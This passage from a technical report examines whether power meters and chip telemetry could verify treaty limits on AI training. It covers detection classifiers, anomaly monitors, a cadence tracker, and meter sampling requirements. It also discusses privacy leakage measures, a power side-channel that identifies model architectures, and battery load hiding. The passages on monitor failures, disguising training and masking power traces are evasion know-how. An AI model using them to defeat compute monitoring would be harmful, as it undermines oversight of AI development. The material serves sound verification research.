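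Rahman and Tajdari took readings much less often but measured more things. They recorded the chip's power, temperature, memory in use, two measures of utilization, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction once a second. They tested hardware ranging from a laptop GPU to servers with eight data-center accelerators. Using 30-second windows, their random forest missed about 1% of the training and mistook 3.06% of everything else for training.

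One reading a second is too slow to follow a pattern that repeats about once a second. The classifier could still succeed because it used other evidence, such as how much memory a job filled in its first seconds and how power varied with memory use. A facility meter would supply only one of the nine signals, power, and would combine it across many chips, so the 98.2% is not an estimate of what a power meter could achieve at the same sampling rate.

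Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect training and inference to differ. Working backwards through a model takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An observer can't apply this ratio directly to readings from an outside meter, because the meter doesn't measure how much text the chip processed, and a long stretch of inference could use as much energy as a short stretch of training.

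### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both classifiers learned from labeled examples of training workloads. Kimpson instead tested Scher and Thiergart's proposal to record only permitted work and look for departures from it. The test chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, and the permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

An algorithm called an isolation forest learned from five-second windows of this work. It makes repeated random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to isolate each window. Unusual windows need fewer cuts and get higher scores. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows crossed the threshold.

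The model flagged nearly all training windows, although it was built without any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, but in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the alarm came a median of 3 seconds after the first training step.

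The false-alarm rate is much less certain. There was one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time and none in the 28 minutes of text generation. Those 28 minutes are too short to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour during text generation, and the test day included no prompt reading.

The monitor also depends heavily on complete recordings. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle, which is at least an obvious failure. Kimpson then added idle time to the recordings used to set the threshold, but not to those used to train the model. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so nothing showed that it had stopped working.

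A verifier could detect a faulty monitor by running some known training on the chip. In Kimpson's data, the working monitor flagged every window of such training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A monitor might pass this check and still miss work that more closely resembles what was declared.

An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

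### Finding the cadence in facility power

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the readings of a facility meter because they had no measurements from a real facility. In their simulation, one large job, either a training run or inference, accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust an already trained model, share the other 10%. The detector therefore has to find one strong line among weak ones that are always present.

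They adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone of changing pitch. The software cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. Strength here means the natural logarithm of the power at one frequency divided by the frame's median, so 0 is typical and 2 is about seven times the median. The software then looks for the path through the frames that collects the most strength, with a penalty for each change of frequency:

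V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, and L is the strength at that frequency and frame. The penalty λ is 1 for each step to a neighboring frequency. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard tool for hidden Markov models, finds the best path. The hidden state here is the cadence at each moment rather than which appliances are on.

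Suppose a line has a strength of 2 in every frame. If it never moves, V is 2. If it moves one step from each frame to the next, V is (72 − 35)/36, or about 1.03. Both scores exceed the threshold of about 0.91, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that only 1% of traces without the large training run would exceed it. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, so a path that follows it incurs a large penalty. Their example of an inference trace scored 0.73.

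The tracker found every undisguised training run when the cadence was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A conventional search for a line at a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose cadence wandered with a standard deviation of 0.4 hertz.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single compliant facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that accumulates evidence across windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run, and define p as the share that score at least as high. They convert p into e = 1/(2√p) and keep a running product of these values. A window that just makes the top 1% (p = 0.01) multiplies the product by 5, while a middling one (p = 0.5) multiplies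 it by about 0.7. An alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, so five top-1% windows in a row would be enough. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, this rule raised three false alarms.

All of these rates come from simulation. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, and Ko and Zhu report that its traces resemble public ones and fit the experience of data-center engineers. They could not test it more precisely because companies do not publish facility-scale measurements. The inference half has weaker support, since nobody has checked it against measured traces. This matters most for false alarms, because the detector's threshold is set using simulated inference. If real inference is more regular than the model assumes, innocent facilities would trigger alarms more often. The rule for accumulating evidence also assumes that false alarms in different windows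 are independent, but a persistent job at a real facility could cause a long series of them.

Measurements of single chips can't fill this gap. On one A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, the cadence changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only about 0.4%, because the chip never paused to exchange results with others. Kimpson and colleagues planned to record many chips training together through an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment.

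### How fast the meter has to be

Kimpson and colleagues varied the simulated meter to find the slowest one that would work. Two settings matter: how often the meter takes a reading, and how long a period each reading averages over.

| Meter setting | Undisguised training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
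| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

Averaging each reading over τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a fluctuation of frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. Half a second of averaging leaves a 1-hertz fluctuation with about 64% of its amplitude. One second of averaging removes it completely, however many readings the meter takes, because each reading covers one full cycle.

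The minimum of two readings a second assumes that the meter, like the simulated one, doesn't sharply filter out fast changes before sampling. At that rate, a meter can't correctly represent frequencies above 1 hertz, which include half the range of training cadences. These cadences appear at false, lower frequencies instead (1.3 hertz shows up at 0.7), where the tracker can still find the line. A meter with a sharp filter would remove them, and would need about 3.4 readings a second to preserve the whole search band. An agreement that specified only "2 hertz" could therefore result in meters that miss many training runs.

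The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also make detection harder. When the simulated equipment suppressed at least 90% of the fluctuation at 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, detection fell to between 45 and 63%. Power smoothing could weaken this fluctuation further.

Eibl and Engel's household rule, which limits the reading interval to half an appliance's running time, gives a similar minimum reading rate. If a training run's cycle repeats once a second, each computing phase lasts 0.55 to 0.8 seconds, so the rule requires about 2.5 to 3.6 readings a second. The agreement is only approximate, because the tracker needs to detect the rhythm, not the full height of each step. Still, it suggests that the relation between reading interval and event length carries over from homes to AI facilities better than the methods for identifying events do.

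Household readings taken every 15 minutes are 1,800 times less frequent than the minimum. By the formula above, averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 1/2,800 of a once-a-second fluctuation. The 15-megawatt swing in the earlier example would shrink to about 5 kilowatts, and four readings an hour would not reveal that this remainder came from a one-second cycle. Many smart meters can provide readings inside the home every 1 to 10 seconds, but even these are too slow for reliable detection. A treaty meter would thus have to take readings more often than a household meter, but far less often than the laboratory probes.

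The start and end of a long training run would still show in 15-minute readings, but a large inference job or a scientific simulation could produce the same change in power use.

### What energy totals can and cannot show

When averaging removes the rhythm from the readings, a verifier has to rely on the facility's total energy use. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied such totals, measured the energy that A100 chips used per arithmetic operation. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the number format and the data. For 16-bit operations alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. One megajoule could therefore power between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 9.1 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations.

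Kimpson and colleagues summarize the uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation that a verifier cannot rule out from an energy total. A β of 1 equals the most the machine could do in the same period using the number format that the host declared. When the verifier can confirm that format but knows nothing else, β is at most 1.16. The value can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format. They also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, in which one job did more work than the other, by up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, which is too much for a verifier to ignore.

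The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and the location of data in its memory, estimate standby power closely, and assume that any undeclared work resembles ordinary language-model computation. No method for independently observing the clock speed is ready for use. These figures come from on-chip energy counters on one type of GPU. A facility's total power reading would include cooling and electrical losses, which add uncertainty.

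An energy total is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At 1.10 picojoules each, that many operations would take about 31 gigawatt-hours. A site full of A100s that used 5 gigawatt-hours could not have completed such a run with 16-bit numbers. More efficient chips would lower the 31 gigawatt-hour figure, so a verifier would have to recalculate it for each generation of hardware. A site could also use far more energy than this without training anything.

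### How far the household comparison holds

A data center's total power draw is the sum of its devices' draws, as in a home. When many chips change power together, Hart's method can't find the separate steps, but the cadence tracker can follow their shared rhythm, which gets stronger as the number of chips grows.

Detecting a rhythm also provides less information than load disaggregation. A high score from the tracker means that a strong, slowly changing line is present, but it does not show how much of the facility's power belongs to that line. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning or small training runs, which produce lines of their own, the verifier would have to work out which job a line came from and how large that job was. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require energy measurements, with all their uncertainty.

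Household methods often use a library of appliance signatures. The cadence tracker doesn't need one, because it requires only that training produce a slowly moving line within a known band. Kimpson's monitor needs a complete library of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it. A gap like this would lead a verifier to accuse a compliant host, whereas a utility that fails to recognize a new kitchen gadget loses only a little accuracy. A company that serves many models to a changing mix of customers would need a far larger library than the one Kimpson tested.

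The library also needs recordings from more than one day. In an exploratory test, Kimpson fitted a model to ten windows from about four minutes of text generation. It flagged 11% of the rest of the same recording, but 29% of text generation from other days. Four minutes is very little data, so a longer recording from a single day might do better. The main monitor, which used recordings from several days, flagged 0.6% of text generation on the test day.

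Classifiers should transfer to unfamiliar AI facilities more easily than to unfamiliar homes, because AI facilities use a smaller range of hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari removed one type of GPU from the training data, their classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate on that type. A classifier trained on a single type of data-center GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on the other data-center types, but one trained on a consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-center hardware.

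Changes in the workload itself can cause more trouble. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that, on a single GPU, a model fitted only to power traces of training in the Llama family of language models also recognized training in the Qwen family. But when Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same type of chip, one classified every window of prompt reading as training, and the other classified only 2.4% of them that way. A verifier could not have known in advance from the classifiers themselves which one to trust. No one has tested whether such methods transfer from single chips to a facility meter.

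Some computing loads resemble training as closely as the kettle in the earlier example resembled the heater. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model but have a similar cycle, including a non-AI program with a repeating loop, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that oscillates. Three detectors that perfectly separated training from ordinary simulated inference classified all five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to facilities whose work resembles the ordinary simulated inference.

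Loads of this kind could well occur in practice. The power controller of a real A100 produced its own spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. Servers that only read prompts, or that process large batches offline, may also work in regular cycles. Gravitational-wave observatories face a similar problem and keep catalogs of the lines their own instruments produce. A verifier could compile a catalog for each facility, but would need access to the hardware. Without one, a steady rhythm is a reason to ask the host for an explanation, since it could have another cause, just as a regular evening load in Sacramento could have been a pool pump.

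A host might try to mislead whoever is monitoring it, unlike the residents in household experiments and the operators in the supercomputer studies. Across the four AI studies, deliberate disguise lowered some detection rates and usually took some of the host's computing power.

In another respect, a host can be far more cooperative than a resident, since an agreement could require it to declare and demonstrate every workload. The verifier could then treat anything undeclared as an anomaly, without having to recognize every possible kind of training. Kimpson's results suggest that inspectors would need to witness the recording of these demonstrations, spread the recordings over several days, and keep testing the monitor with work that it should flag.

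## Separating what a verifier may learn from what it may not

Even a host that declares and demonstrates every workload has secrets, and an agreement would have to specify which of them the meter may expose. A *permitted inference* is a conclusion that the rules allow the recipient to draw from the readings. A *forbidden inference* is one that the readings would support but the rules do not allow.

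In billing, the information the utility needs is easy to separate from what residents mostly want to hide, which is when they use power. At a flat price, the utility needs only one total per home. Two homes that each use 300 kilowatt-hours in a month owe the same amount, even if one family cooks every night and the other spends half the month abroad. Separate day and night prices complicate this only slightly, because the utility then needs two totals.

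A treaty verifier can't rely on a facility's total energy use, because it needs to know what the facility is doing, specifically whether it is training a model. The verifier has to examine how power use changes over time, and those changes would also reveal the host's technical methods. Giaconi and colleagues warn that the power profiles of factories and data centers may reveal sensitive business information to competitors. Under a treaty, a rival state might receive these profiles.

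### Choosing what to release

The problem has a standard form in information theory. Let X be the full power trace, U the permitted answer and S the secret. The recipient sees only a release, Y, computed from X. Y could be the trace itself, a blurred copy, a monthly total or a single yes or no. A good rule for producing Y keeps it informative about U while limiting what it reveals about S.

*Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2010) proposed a general framework of this kind for large collections of data. It allows for outside knowledge and for repeated queries to the same source. Both would matter under a treaty, because a verifier may also have satellite images and intelligence reports, and would probably monitor a site for years.

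Rajagopalan, Sankar and colleagues applied the idea to household meters in *Smart Meter Privacy* (2011). They judge a release's usefulness by how close it stays to the true trace, measured by average squared difference, so their version has no separate U. For each amount of error the utility would tolerate, they look for the release that leaks least. They hoped customers could then choose their own balance between privacy and usefulness, perhaps with an incentive from the utility to reveal more.

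### Mutual information

Rajagopalan and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

I(S;Y) = Σ p(s,y) · log₂ [ p(s,y) / (p(s) · p(y)) ]

The sum covers every combination of secret and release, and the result is in bits. Suppose a resident is home half the time, and the release is a single reading, "high" or "low". The reading is high 90% of the time when the resident is home, and low 90% of the time when the resident is away. The two matching combinations then have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two mismatches 0.05 each. The mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits of the 1-bit secret. If the reading matched only half the time, it would reveal nothing about whether the resident was home.

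Mutual information is an average, so a low value can hide rare but complete exposure. A reading that is right 56% of the time leaks about 0.01 bits. A release that fully reveals the secret of one resident in a hundred and is blank for the rest leaks about the same amount.

Small leaks also add up when the secret stays the same. An observer who goes with the majority of 300 independent readings, each right 56% of the time, will be wrong only about 2% of the time. A training run may keep roughly the same iteration time for weeks, so a host can't judge its exposure from one five-minute trace.

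For a load that follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) model with memory, Rajagopalan and colleagues found that the best release filters out the frequencies that contain little power. This removes the fainter details but keeps most of the information about energy use. Suppose a trace has two independent components with variances of 9 and 1, and the utility tolerates a total squared error of 2. The best rule allows each component an error of 1. That equals the weak component's whole variance, so the release omits it. The strong component is released with some distortion and leaks ½ · log₂(9/1), or about 1.6 bits per reading.

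At a training facility, this rule could protect the wrong things. The cadence may be among the strongest fluctuations in the trace, so a release designed to stay close to the original would tend to preserve it. The Gaussian result also depends on a simple relation between the secret and the load, and Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the true relation is generally unknown. A host may know how its methods affect its power draw, but explaining this to the verifier could reveal part of the secret.

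A treaty therefore needs U back in the framework. If Y reveals U exactly, the leakage splits into two parts:

I(S;Y) = I(S;U) + I(S;Y|U)

The first part is what the permitted answer alone reveals about the secret. For example, a truthful "yes" to whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations reveals something about the host's resources to a rival. No processing can remove this part without degrading the answer. The second part is whatever the release reveals beyond the answer. A host that has signed the agreement has accepted the first part, so only the second gives it grounds to object. The equation is a standard identity, but using it to separate a host's legitimate objections from its illegitimate ones is this report's inference, not a result from the smart-meter literature.

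### Errors in a test and errors in an estimate

Mutual information depends on how likely the secret was before the reading. If the resident in the example is home 99% of the time, the same reading leaks only about 0.02 bits, although it is as reliable as before. This makes mutual information awkward to use in a treaty, because the two sides are unlikely to agree on how probable cheating is.

Hypothesis-testing error avoids the problem. It measures how often an observer errs when choosing between two explanations, such as "the oven is on" and "the oven is off". Giaconi and colleagues describe fixing the false-alarm rate and finding the lowest miss rate any test could achieve. As the number of independent readings n grows, that miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−nD), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of readings differs between the two explanations. In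 the example, D is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, so each further reading eventually cuts the lowest possible miss rate by a factor of nearly six.

Fisher information suits a secret that is a number, such as an iteration time. It measures how strongly the readings respond to a small change in that number. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than one divided by the Fisher information. Suppose a training run's iterations average one second and vary independently by about 10%, as in Ko and Zhu's model. An observer who timed 300 of them, about five minutes' worth, would have Fisher information of 300/0.1², or 30,000. The standard error of an average estimated from timings alone would then be at least about 0.006 seconds, which is small enough to distinguish runs whose iteration times differ by a few percent.

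Arrieta, Esnaola and Effros (2019), in *Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters*, explain that many leakage measures differ only in the loss they assume an observer is trying to minimize. Mutual information, which many battery controls aim to reduce, fits an observer who assigns probabilities and keeps revising them as readings arrive. A verifier mainly needs to reach a verdict, so hypothesis-testing error is the natural measure of how useful the readings are for that purpose. Fisher information better measures how well a rival could estimate the host's iteration time. An agreement might need both hypothesis-testing error, to show that the meter works, and Fisher information, to show that it does not reveal too much.

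### How far the measures disagree

*Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2024) evaluated 25 measures that researchers had used to judge household load hiding. It applied seven tests, using 50 traces of minute-by-minute readings and 50 of half-hourly readings. A good measure's privacy score should, for instance, rise as noise increases and be lowest when the trace is unchanged. Only five measures passed at least six of the tests. Only two of those five, conditional entropy and a version of mutual information, ranked traces the same way.

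The choice of tests is partly subjective. One test requires a measure to give the same value when the original and released traces are swapped. Conditional entropy fails this test badly, but it ranks releases by privacy in exactly the same order as mutual information.

Arzamasov and Böhm's artificial household gives clearer evidence because they knew the right answer. Four devices run one at a time, for six hours a day each, and each draws a random amount of power within its own range. The first draws 0 to 1 units, the second 1 to 2, and so on. The secret is which device is running. In this table, a higher value means less privacy.

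| What the meter shows | Mutual information (bits) | Coefficient of determination (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| A random value from the whole range | 0.04 | 0 |
| A random value from the running device's range | 2 | 0.88 |
| The same, but with the second and fourth devices' ranges swapped | 2 | 0.07 |
| The same, but with the ranges swapped in another way | 2 | 0.51 |

With four equally likely devices, the secret is exactly 2 bits. Mutual information correctly shows that all of it leaks in the last three cases to an observer who knows the swap. R², which measures how well a straight line relates the two traces, makes the third case look almost private, which would be true only for an observer who didn't know about the swap. Another version of mutual information, proposed as an improvement, rated the second case as more private than the first, although it is less private.

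Even the best measure depends heavily on how an analyst calculates it. For the minute-by-minute traces, the median estimate of mutual information was 0.06 bits with one common method and setting, and 1.46 bits with another. If an agreement capped leakage at 0.1 bits without specifying the method, both sides could claim to be right. Arzamasov and Böhm did not include hypothesis-testing error or Fisher information among their 25 measures, and they studied only one household secret in detail, so their ranking can't be assumed to apply to a facility.

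### Hiding occupancy while keeping appliance data

A release can be very useful without resembling the original trace. *RepEL*, by Bovornkeeratiroj, Iyengar and colleagues, is designed to hide whether anybody is home (S) while letting an online service work out how much energy each appliance uses (U).

RepEL uses a home battery. When a resident turns on the stove, the battery powers it, so the meter records no change. The system stores the stove's power pattern and later recharges the battery from the grid in the same pattern. The meter then records what looks like a stove in use, though nobody may be cooking. RepEL doesn't alter the refrigerator and other background loads, because they don't depend on anyone being home. The readings remain accurate, since the home does draw that power when the meter records it.

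The system picks replay times at random, with every time of day equally likely by default. When the battery is below half charge, the system replays the largest stored load to refill it. Above half charge, it replays the smallest to leave room for recharging later. When the battery is full, the system has to delay replays.

Bovornkeeratiroj and colleagues simulated RepEL on recorded household data, with a 13.5 kilowatt-hour battery. They counted an appliance run as leaked if the battery ran out before covering the whole run. Of 19 homes in Austin, Texas, nearly two-thirds leaked fewer than 10% of runs, and four leaked none. In more than two-thirds of the homes, appliance energy changed by less than 3%. Doubling the battery's size cut the median home's leak rate to about 2%.

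They then ran an occupancy detector on data from four Swiss homes and scored it on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. It scored between 0.03 and 0.11 in three homes, and 0.33 in the fourth because the residents were home so much that there were few empty periods to fill with replays. An older method, which flattens the load into steps, hid occupancy slightly better but distorted the appliance data far more. When a disaggregation program estimated appliance use from the altered traces, its average error was 64% with the older method and 6.5% with RepEL.

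Bovornkeeratiroj and colleagues tested only one occupancy detector and offer no guarantee against others. Replays in one sample home came between 1 and 42 hours after the original use, so a long holiday would eventually show up as a lack of cooking and laundry. They suggest replaying the previous week's loads during an absence, but a long absence would require a larger battery.

RepEL's trace would score poorly on squared error because the stove appears at the wrong time, but the service can still estimate the stove's consumption. This example supports defining U explicitly instead of relying on closeness to the original.

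RepEL's solution does not suit an AI facility, however, because it hides when a load ran and preserves the load's shape. A verifier needs to know whether training took place and for how long, while the host may want to keep the shape of the power cycle private. RepEL also lets its user imitate any daily routine, which no verifier could accept.

### What a facility trace might reveal

The evidence for what a facility meter would expose is uneven. In the table, "demonstrated" means shown on real equipment, "simulated" means shown only in artificial traces, and "conjectured" means inferred from how training works, with no supporting test at a facility meter. The last column shows one plausible way for an agreement to separate what a verifier may learn from what it may not.

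| What the trace might show | Status | Permitted or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A large synchronized run is under way | Simulated | Permitted |
| When the run starts and how long it lasts | Conjectured | Permitted if the agreement limits total training |
| Interruptions and restarts | Conjectured | Open to dispute |
| Iteration time, and changes in it | Simulated | Forbidden unless the host declares it |
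| The model's architecture | Demonstrated on single chips; conjectured at a facility | Forbidden |

The conjectures about timing are probably right, since even 15-minute readings should show when a large run starts and stops. An interruption would also show as a sudden drop in power if all the chips stopped together. A rival could infer from frequent interruptions how reliable the host's hardware is, but the verifier might need to know about them to calculate how much training took place.

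Iteration time is the hardest detail to withhold from a verifier, because the evidence that a training run is happening also reveals it. The tracker of Kimpson and colleagues detects a run by tracing its cadence, the number of iterations per second, over time. The iteration time is one divided by the cadence. The tracker works in steps of 0.0625 hertz, so for a run that repeats once a second, a single 16-second frame gives the iteration time to within about 3%. In one simulated trace, the tracker's estimate matched a steady cadence. In another, it followed a cadence that wandered across most of the band, missing only part of one brief excursion. These are single examples from a study of detection, so they don't establish how accurate such estimates would usually be.

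The iteration time depends on the model, the hardware and the amount of data in each iteration. An observer can't determine all three from the iteration time alone, but can narrow the possibilities by combining it with other information. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose that 40,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and complete an iteration every second. Together they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per iteration, enough for 400 billion parameters and 6.7 million tokens, or for 200 billion parameters and about 13 million tokens. If the model's size had already leaked, an observer could use the meter to estimate the amount of data per iteration. Sankar and colleagues included this problem of outside knowledge in their framework. Changes in the iteration time could reveal more, such as trouble with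 the host's chips or network.

The overlap is much greater in the evidence than in the answer. If the verifier learns only that training is under way, the cadence could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz, a range of about 16 of the tracker's steps. If all the steps were equally likely, revealing the right one would give away about 4 bits more than the answer alone. In the equation above, those bits belong to the second part of the leakage, the part a host could reasonably object to.

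Averaging each reading over a full second hides the iteration time, but it also destroys most of the evidence for training. One alternative is for a trusted device to run the tracker and release only a yes-or-no verdict, which reveals at most one bit. Another is for the host to give up the secrecy of its iteration time and declare it at the start. The verifier would then be allowed to know it and could check for a line at the declared frequency. Baker and colleagues favor matching declared jobs to expected signatures, which would probably require something close to this.

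### Recognizing a model from one chip's power

Architecture may be a more valuable secret than iteration time. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Energon* that power readings from a single GPU can distinguish different configurations of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes data through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that relate parts of the input to one another. Bigger configurations made the GPU draw more power and heat up faster.

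Chaudhuri and colleagues imagined an attacker who rents part of a cloud GPU while another customer runs a model on the rest. The GPU's power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, and users could read them without special privileges. The researchers made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, taking about seven readings a second. They trained a neural network on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the others.

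For nine models that the researchers had built, the network always identified the number of attention heads, then identified the number of layers with at least 96% accuracy. For eight publicly available language models, it named the correct family 89% of the time on average, and accuracy stayed close to that when another job shared the chip. Within the two families studied further, it always distinguished the variants. NVIDIA responded that users with sensitive workloads should disable such readings.

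The network chose from a short list of models and had trained on recordings of every one, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar design. The chip also started each recording at the same temperature, and the experiments covered only inference. Still, the finding fits a wider pattern. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) lists model architectures and confidential inputs among the secrets researchers have extracted from devices' power use. It also stresses that what an attacker can do depends heavily on how they obtain the readings.

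A treaty meter would probably take readings slightly more often than Chaudhuri and colleagues did, so a low sampling rate alone would not protect the host. Placing the meter at the facility level might, because it would measure the total power of thousands of chips, whose fluctuations partly cancel when they serve independent requests. Relative to total power, the fluctuation of 10,000 independent servers is about a hundredth of a single server's. Fluctuations from synchronized training would not cancel, and differences in average power would still appear in the total, so the readings from a hall devoted to one model might still reveal something about that model.

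Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a simulated facility meter could detect training, but not whether it could distinguish architectures. Their work therefore provides no facility-level counterpart to *Energon*, and it remains a conjecture that *Energon*'s results for one chip extend to a whole data hall.

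## Hiding a load with a battery

A resident who wants the power trace to reveal less can change the load itself instead of processing the readings. RepEL did this by replaying an appliance's power pattern at another time. Most household designs simply use a battery to hold the meter's reading steady while the home's demand rises and falls. Researchers call any such use of storage *load hiding*. AI data centers have begun to adopt similar equipment to protect the power grid, and that equipment would change what a treaty meter records.

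### What the meter records

The battery and its controller sit between the meter and the home's circuit breakers. McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello (2011), in *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring*, describe the effect with one equation:

u(t) = d(t) + b(t)

Here d(t) is the appliances' demand, u(t) is the power that the meter records, and b(t) is the rate at which the battery charges, which is negative when it discharges. Suppose the controller aims for a steady reading of 500 watts in a home where the refrigerator and background load together draw 350. The other 150 watts charge the battery. When somebody switches on a 2,000-watt kettle, the battery supplies 1,850 watts and the reading stays at 500. Running the kettle for three minutes drains about 93 watt-hours from the battery, which then takes 37 minutes to recharge at 150 watts.

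The reading is still accurate because the home does draw 500 watts from the grid. McLaughlin and colleagues required accurate readings, since false ones would disrupt billing and grid management. But a battery can run empty or fill up, and it can't deliver more than its maximum power. Load hiding still leaks information, much of it because of these limits.

### Flat lines and steps

Kalogridis, Denic and colleagues (2011), in *Privacy protection system and metrics for hiding electrical events*, treat a home battery as a communication channel that distorts a message, which is the home's true demand. Their work builds on a 2010 policy called best effort, in which the battery holds the meter reading constant whenever it can. When it can't, changes in demand show up in the reading.

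McLaughlin and colleagues' load-leveling method adds a plan for those moments. Normally the controller holds a target load. If the battery runs low, the controller switches to a second constant level that recharges the battery as fast as is safe, then returns to normal at 80% charge. If the battery fills up, the controller lowers the meter reading to just below current demand, so that the battery slowly discharges. After each interruption, the new target is the average of the old one and the home's mean demand since the previous interruption.

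McLaughlin and colleagues simulated this policy on second-by-second readings from four homes, using a battery that stored 6 kilowatt-hours and could deliver about 7 kilowatts. They then looked for matching pairs of edges, a rise and a later fall of nearly the same size, because Hart's method and its successors depend on such pairs. The daily averages in this table are their totals divided by the length of each recording.

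| Home | Pairs per day without the battery | Real pairs per day still visible | Of these, larger than about 60 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-bedroom house | 5,590 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Two-bedroom house | 3,700 | 104 | 1.1 |
| Apartment | 5,885 | 122 | 3.1 |
| Townhouse | 5,103 | 263 | 4.4 |

McLaughlin and colleagues emphasize the last column. They set aside changes no larger than a light bulb's because a controller could imitate them by slightly varying the battery's output, but they did not simulate this. They also argue that the surviving real pairs are hard to find among the false ones the battery creates. That argument is weak for the smaller loads, because 7,640 of the 8,120 pairs left in the townhouse's leveled trace were real.

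The larger surviving edges came from appliances that drew more than the target load and the battery could supply together, or that ran while the battery was recharging. Recharging took less than 10% of the time in every home, but 24 to 57% of all surviving edges occurred during it.

An observer who knows the battery's control policy can learn more than one who only looks for pairs. *Minimizing Private Data Disclosures in the Smart Grid* (Yang et al., 2012) showed that the exact size of some load changes can be recovered under both best effort and load leveling. A battery already at its maximum output can't offset a further rise in demand, so a 2,000-watt rise increases the meter reading by 2,000 watts. The observer can also infer mean demand from changes in the target. Each new target is the average of the old target and mean demand since the last interruption, so if the target falls from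 4 to 3 kilowatts, that mean must have been 2 kilowatts.

Yang's alternative restricts the reading to certain values, such as whole kilowatts. A demand of 2.3 kilowatts then appears as either 2 or 3, and the battery makes up the difference, so the reading doesn't show the exact size of a change. Yang and co-authors tested four versions of this policy, and all leaked less than the two older policies, as measured by mutual information. But the reading still has to stay near demand, so a long period of heavy use shows up as higher readings.

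All three policies leave slow changes visible. McLaughlin and colleagues designed theirs to hide minute-to-minute activity, not the difference between day and night, and they acknowledge that a leveled trace can still suggest whether anybody is home. In the five-bedroom house, consumption fell sharply while the residents were away for a week on spring break, and a 6 kilowatt-hour battery could not have hidden the drop.

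The batteries would have cost about $1,000 in 2011. Lead-acid batteries like these wear out faster if they discharge below 20%, so the controller kept the charge between 20 and 90%, which left 4.2 kilowatt-hours usable. If a battery returns 85% of the energy put into it, storing 4 kilowatt-hours a day also wastes about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest recovering some of the cost by charging when electricity is cheap.

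### The least a battery can leak

Engineers devised these policies by judgment, and their tests don't show the most privacy a battery of a given size could provide. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015) found this maximum exactly for a simplified home.

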